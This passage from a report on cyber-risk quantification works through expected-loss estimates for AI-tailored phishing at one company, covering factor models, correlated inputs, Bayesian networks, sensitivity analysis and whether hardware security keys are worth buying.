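If the analyst replaces the trial with a hacking benchmark that the model would pass half the time whether or not it doubles the click rate, the same formula gives 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.35) = 30%, which is the analyst's starting estimate. A high score on a test unrelated to phishing should not change the phishing estimate. If it does, somebody must have judged that the two abilities go together, and the new estimate can be no better than that judgement.

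### The dispute over multiplying guesses

One critic of the SaferAI models argues that little is learned from multiplying the factors and that it would be better to ask experts directly how much damage a new AI model will cause. The SaferAI models keep defences fixed and treat the number of attempts and the damage per attack as unrelated. An expert who answers the direct question can consider that many more criminals will try an attack if it becomes very profitable, and that companies will improve their defences and governments may step in if losses grow.

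SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier. If asked about total damage, each expert may imagine a different attack, and nobody can see why their answers differ. Estimating factors separately also shows where an increase comes from, which helps a company decide what to defend. The researchers cite a textbook on expert judgement that refers to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates. They concede that these studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs.

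The critic doubts that easier agreement is an advantage. Suppose all the experts accept 2,000 attempts a year, a 6% chance of success and $800,000 of damage per success, which gives an expected loss of $96 million a year. If some of them would still have predicted $20 million when asked for the total directly, and others $1 billion, they must disagree with the formula itself, and their agreement on its inputs hides this. SaferAI accepts that the biggest drawback of its models for now is probably that they treat attackers and defenders as fixed, but it doubts that experts would account for how each side reacts any better in their heads. It hopes to collect both direct and model-based estimates and use the direct ones to find where the models are unrealistic.

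Murray and colleagues add that explicit numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the yearly figures show no change, its makers know they have to review it. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" would fit almost any outcome. This is a good argument for stating numbers, but it works only if the ranges are narrow, because almost no yearly total could contradict a forecast of $9 million to $1.7 billion.

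The dispute is easier to settle inside a single company, which can estimate the same loss both ways and compare the results with its own history. Suppose the security team, asked directly, expects a phishing loss once in ten years. An analyst working from the factors assumes 1,000 delivered messages a year, the 10.4% click rate from Braunschweig and a 1% chance that a click causes a loss, or about one loss a year. If the company has had no known phishing loss in the past five years, the chance of that outcome was about 61% under the team's estimate and less than 1% under the analyst's.

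The analyst should then look for the factor that is wrong. The click rate comes from thousands of real recipients, though at a different workplace, while the 1% is a guess. Unless attackers have only recently improved or the company has missed some losses, the analyst should revise the 1% first.

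## A worked estimate for one organisation

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees wants to estimate how much AI phishing adds to its expected losses. In the loss scenario, criminals email employees a link to a fake login page, use a stolen password to take over a mailbox, and change the bank details on a supplier's invoice. The company bears the loss. Each delivered message counts as one threat event.

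| Input | Value | Grade | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing messages delivered per year | 2,000 | Own record, but incomplete | Invented |
| Click rate, generic message | 4.1% | Experiment | Braunschweig |
| Click rate, AI-tailored message | 10% | Experiment | Braunschweig, rounded |
| Chance that a click becomes a loss event | 0.5% | Own record, if the company has had enough losses | Invented |
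| Mean loss per event | $150,000 | Outside record | Invented, but close to the FBI's mean for business email compromise |
| Share of messages that AI tailors (f) | 0 to 1 | No record | Invented |
| Growth in the number of messages | 1 to 10 times | No record | Invented |

Security companies' estimates of AI-written email don't supply f, because they cover caught messages and don't show which ones AI tailored to the recipient.

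Without any AI tailoring, the estimate is:

2,000 messages × 4.1% = 82 clicks a year

82 clicks × 0.5% = 0.41 loss events a year

0.41 loss events × $150,000 = $61,500 a year

At this rate, the company would have a 13% chance of going five years without a loss, so five loss-free years would be only weak evidence that the 0.5% figure is too high.

### Adding AI-tailored messages

If AI tailors a share f of the messages, the average click rate becomes

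(1 − f) × 4.1% + f × 10%

| Share tailored by AI | Messages | Average click rate | Loss events per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 4.1% | 0.41 | $61,500 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 4.69% | 0.469 | $70,350 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 7.05% | 0.705 | $105,750 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10% | 1 | $150,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 10% | 10 | $1,500,000 |

The experiment gives a ratio of about 2.4 between the two click rates, but it doesn't measure the share or the number of messages. Changing those two inputs raises the estimate from $70,350 to $1.5 million, about 21-fold. Most of that increase comes from assuming ten times as many messages, which is a stress test, not a forecast. The number of reported phishing sites rose by only about 1% between 2024 and 2025.

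The company is also unlikely to lose $1.5 million this way over a full year. At ten loss events a year, it has only an 8% chance of getting through the first three months without one. After one or two redirected payments, it would presumably tighten its payment checks, which would lower the 0.5%.

A share of 1 may be unrealistic too, since only 52% of the staff at Braunschweig had a public profile that an attacker could use. If the same were true here and attackers wrote to everyone equally, the share could not exceed 0.52, and the expected loss with 2,000 messages would be at most about $107,000. Both figures could be higher if attackers wrote only to people with public profiles.

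### Using the like-for-like click ratio

The ratio of 2.4 overstates the effect of tailoring because it compares different kinds of people. Among people with public profiles, the ratio was 2.1 against the human-written generic message and 1.5 against the AI-written one. The ratio of 2.1 suits a company whose attackers have not used AI before, but 1.5 is more suitable if they already use it to write generic messages.

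The table keeps the company's 4.1% for generic messages and multiplies it by each ratio.

| Click ratio | AI share 0.1 | AI share 1 | AI share 1, ten times the messages | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | $70,350 | $150,000 | $1,500,000 | 21 |
| 2.1 | $68,265 | $129,150 | $1,291,500 | 19 |
| 1.5 | $64,575 | $92,250 | $922,500 | 14 |

Correcting the ratio from 2.4 to 2.1 lowers the estimate for full tailoring by 14%. Sampling error affects the estimate more, because the 95% confidence interval for the corrected ratio is 1.2 to 3.5, which corresponds to an expected loss of about $74,000 to $215,000 for the same 2,000 messages.

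### The ratio form

The company can separate the effect of AI from the level of its losses. Let T be threat event frequency, S susceptibility and M mean loss magnitude, with 0 for the year without AI tailoring and 1 for the year with it. Expected annual loss is T × S × M in both years, so dividing one by the other gives

E₁ ÷ E₀ = (T₁ ÷ T₀) × (S₁ ÷ S₀) × (M₁ ÷ M₀)

The change in expected loss is the product of the changes in the three factors. For example, if the number of messages doubles, susceptibility rises by half and the mean loss stays the same, expected loss triples.

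To see what a click experiment contributes, suppose that a tailored message is r times as likely to get a click as a generic one, that a click on it is k times as likely to cause a loss, and that the loss is m times as large. Each tailored message then has r × k × m times the expected loss of a generic one. If the total number of messages grows by a factor v and AI tailors a share f of them,

E₁ ÷ E₀ = v × (1 − f + f × r × k × m)

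A demonstration supplies r. It gives the whole relative change only under these conditions:

- The number of delivered messages stays the same (v = 1).
- AI tailors all of them (f = 1), or the analyst knows the share from elsewhere.
- A click is as likely to lead to a loss as before (k = 1).
- The mean loss per event stays the same (m = 1).
- The click ratio from the experiment also holds for this company's staff and attackers.

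Czybik and colleagues chose senders from five areas of academic life, including conferences, training courses and international exchange. An accounts clerk at a manufacturer has little reason to open a conference invitation, so an attacker would need different topics, perhaps suppliers or deliveries. The researchers expect the method to work elsewhere but warn that click rates may differ. The ratio may differ too.

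The formula also applies when criminals replace handmade messages with AI-tailored ones. At Braunschweig's ratio of 0.43, the switch raises expected loss only if they send more than 2.3 times as many messages as before.

Even when all the conditions hold, the demonstration can't give the loss in dollars. Suppose two companies are identical except that a click has a 0.5% chance of causing a loss at the first and a 0.05% chance at the second. With a click ratio of 2.1, expected loss rises from $61,500 to $129,150 at the first company and from $6,150 to $12,915 at the second. The relative change is the same, but the first company could justify spending ten times as much to prevent the increase.

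A company with a loss history can multiply its past average annual loss by the ratio. This avoids estimating the number of messages and the chance that a click becomes a loss, but the history may be very short. Two losses in five years gives an estimated rate of 0.4 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 1.4. At $150,000 per loss, the expected annual loss before adjusting for AI could be anywhere from about $7,000 to $217,000.

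### When messages and click rates rise together

The calculations so far rely on the assumption in The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* that the risk factors are independent. That assumption is doubtful for AI phishing, because the same tools could make messages both cheaper to produce and more convincing.

Suppose the company will receive either its usual 2,000 messages or 10,000, and the click rate will be either 4% or 10%. Each value is equally likely. The other inputs stay at 0.5% and $150,000.

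| Messages | Click rate | Expected annual loss | Probability if independent | Probability if they rise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4% | $60,000 | 25% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 10% | $150,000 | 25% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 4% | $300,000 | 25% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 10% | $750,000 | 25% | 50% |

The average volume is 3 times the usual level, and the average click rate is 7%. If the two are independent, their product averages 3 × 0.07 = 0.21, which gives an expected loss of $315,000 a year. If they rise together, the product averages (1 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.27, which gives $405,000. That is 29% higher, even though the average of each input is unchanged. The chance of the worst case, 5 times the usual volume with a 10% click rate, also doubles from 25% to 50%.

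The general rule is

mean of the product = product of the means + covariance

The covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Here it is 0.06 if volume and click rate always rise together.

The link between message volume and click rate could also be negative. A gang that can cash out only a few payments a month may send fewer messages once each one works better. In Lohn and Jackson's model, the best number of messages for avoiding detection also falls as the click rate rises. If high volume always came with the low click rate, the mean product would be 0.15, giving an expected loss of $225,000 a year. An analyst therefore needs a reason to expect a positive link before raising the estimate.

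The effect grows when more factors move together. Suppose the chance that a click becomes a loss is also uncertain, and is either 0.5% or 1%. If the three factors are independent, expected loss is $472,500. If all three rise together, it is $780,000, or 65% more. One reason to expect such links, given in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, is that a model good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. The paper concludes that most current risk models assume independence without much justification.

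Independence is a safer assumption when estimating loss magnitude. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* treats the six forms of loss as independent, but because analysts add them instead of multiplying them, the mean total loss equals the sum of their means even if they are not independent. If the losses tend to occur together, very large totals would still be more likely, since a theft that leads to fines may also drive customers away.

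### Representing the links in a Bayesian network

*A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Wang, Neil and Fenton, 2020) rebuilds FAIR as a Bayesian network called FAIR-BN. Each factor is a node with a table of probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes with arrows to it. Experts can fill in these tables when data are missing.

After converting FAIR to a network, the analyst still has to connect message volume to click rate, through either an arrow or a common cause. Otherwise the two remain independent in the model, as they are in the standard.

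In the example, the analyst could add a node for whether criminals widely adopt AI, with arrows to both volume and click rate. Suppose adoption has a 50% chance. With adoption, high volume and a high click rate each have an 80% chance, and without it each has a 20% chance. Given adoption or its absence, the two are otherwise independent. Then:

P(both high) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%

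Both are low in another 34% of cases, and each of the two mixed cases has a 16% chance. The mean product is 0.232, or about $347,000 a year. This is 10% above the independent estimate, so an imperfect link raises the estimate much less than a perfect one does.

The analyst can then update the network with new evidence. If the company's mail records show a fivefold rise in volume, the chance of widespread adoption increases from 50% to 80%. This raises the chance of the high click rate from 50% to 68%, and the expected click rate from 7% to about 8.1%, without a new click experiment. An ordinary simulation can represent the same link by drawing adoption first and then the other two values, but it is less convenient for this kind of updating.

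These benefits require more inputs. The independent version needs two probabilities, one for high volume and one for a high click rate. The version with adoption needs five, and nobody has the records to calculate them. If every node has two possible values, a node with four arrows pointing to it needs 16 probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* counts ten possible links between pairs of parameters in a model with five parameters, and 45 in a model with ten. It warns that uncertainty about the extra inputs can defeat the purpose of adding them.

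In this example, modelling only the link between volume and click rate is probably enough. Even a perfect positive link adds only 29%, whereas the volume is uncertain by a factor of five. An analyst would therefore gain more from narrowing the volume estimate than from estimating all the other links.

Wang and colleagues show another kind of link, between defence and attack. In their example, an attacker who sees that a company has a certain defence prepares a matching attack with a probability of 90%, compared with 70% without it. The defence costs 100 units and a successful attack costs 200. The total expected cost in their network is 128 with the defence and 144 without it, so the company should buy the defence. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the method, so the example is not evidence about real attackers.

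Their accuracy tests concern the shapes of distributions, not links between factors. They compared FAIR-BN and The Open Group's spreadsheet tool with a simulation of one million draws. When the number of loss events had a long tail, the spreadsheet could badly underestimate extreme losses. In one test, its estimate of the loss exceeded in only 1% of years was 31% too low, while FAIR-BN's was within 1%. A company can avoid this error with an ordinary simulation, without building a network.

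*A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks for smaller organisations, and recommends them for combining data with expert opinion when past records are limited. Most companies have limited records of phishing losses, so this applies to them, but the network's estimate will still be a guess if its inputs are guesses.

### Which inputs matter most

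To rank the inputs, the analyst can vary one at a time and see how much the expected loss changes. The starting point is an AI share of 0.5, a click ratio of 2.1 and no growth in messages, which gives an expected loss of $95,325 a year. The range for the click ratio is its 95% confidence interval, and all the other ranges are invented.

| Input | Range | Expected annual loss | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
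| Chance that a click becomes a loss | 0.05% to 1% | $9,500 to $191,000 | 20 |
| Growth in messages | 1 to 10 times | $95,000 to $953,000 | 10 |
| Mean loss per event | $75,000 to $300,000 | $48,000 to $191,000 | 4 |
| Messages delivered at present | 1,000 to 3,000 | $48,000 to $143,000 | 3 |
| Click ratio | 1.2 to 3.5 | $68,000 to $138,000 | 2.0 |
| Generic click rate | 3% to 6% | $70,000 to $140,000 | 2.0 |
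| AI share | 0.1 to 1 | $68,000 to $129,000 | 1.9 |

The chance that a click becomes a loss has the largest effect on the expected loss in dollars. But if AI doesn't change that chance, it cancels out of the ratio between the two years' losses. An analyst who wants to know only how much AI raises the loss should concentrate on the growth in messages, then on the click ratio and the AI share.

The ranking of inputs depends on the range chosen for each, so an analyst who is overconfident about an input will give it too narrow a range and rank it too low. Changing one input at a time also hides that the effect of one input can depend on another. Raising the AI share from 0.1 to 1 multiplies expected loss by 2.8 if the click ratio is 3.5, but by only 1.18 if the ratio is 1.2.

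Testing whether a stolen password leads to a redirected payment would narrow the most important range in the table. A larger click experiment would be a poor use of this company's money. The growth in messages is harder to study in advance, but the company can watch for it in user reports.

### Two prices for the same protection

Suppose the company can buy phishing-resistant authentication, such as hardware security keys, that would prevent 80% of the losses in this scenario. A supplier might charge $20,000 a year ($20 per employee) or $100,000 a year. The 80% figure and both prices are invented.

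| Assumption about AI | Expected annual loss | Annual saving | Worth $20,000? | Worth $100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tailoring | $61,500 | $49,200 | Yes | No |
| Half tailored, click ratio 2.1 | $95,325 | $76,260 | Yes | No |
| All tailored, 10% click rate | $150,000 | $120,000 | Yes | Yes |
| All tailored, ten times the messages | $1,500,000 | $1,200,000 | Yes | Yes |

The company should buy the keys at $20,000 under every assumption about AI in the table. The Open Group calls an estimate "usefully precise" when more precision would not change the decision. By that test, a range from $61,500 to $1.5 million is precise enough for this purchase. The keys would be worth buying even if they were much less effective, because even without any AI tailoring they need to prevent only a third of the losses to pay for themselves.

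The decision is more sensitive to errors in the company's other inputs. If fewer than about 0.2% of clicks lead to a loss, the keys aren't worth $20,000 when the phishing isn't tailored by AI. The company should check that percentage before the AI share.

At a price of $100,000, the purchase is worthwhile only if expected loss exceeds $125,000. With 2,000 messages and a 10% click rate for tailored ones, AI would have to tailor at least 72% of the messages to reach that level. With the like-for-like ratio of 2.1, the minimum rises to 94%, and with a ratio of 1.5 the purchase is not worthwhile even if AI tailors every message. At this price, the choice of comparison group in the experiment could therefore change the decision.

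Growth in the number of messages could change the decision more easily. If AI tailors half the messages at a ratio of 2.1, the purchase pays for itself on average when the chance of a tenfold rise in messages is above about 3.5%. Two experts could reasonably put that chance at 1% and 10%, and no record would settle the disagreement. In such cases, the Open Group recommends running the analysis with both figures, which here leads to opposite decisions.

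If the company can install the keys quickly, it could wait to buy them until user reports show a sustained rise in phishing. Waiting leaves it exposed, and users may not report the most convincing messages. A company that could not survive one very large fraud might reasonably buy the keys immediately, even though they cost more than they save on average.

The Open Group also recommends labelling a risk "unstable" if losses are rare only because attacks are rare and no control would prevent them. If this company had few phishing losses because few criminals had targeted it, its managers could learn that from the label but not from the $61,500 figure.

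Choosing between protections can be easier than deciding whether to buy one. Suppose a training programme costs the same as the keys but prevents 30% of the losses. The keys then save more whether the expected loss is $6,000 or $1.5 million. This ranking depends on the 80% and 30% figures, which the company can test on its own systems and staff. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly notes that risk models that disagree about the total damage can still agree on which measures work best.
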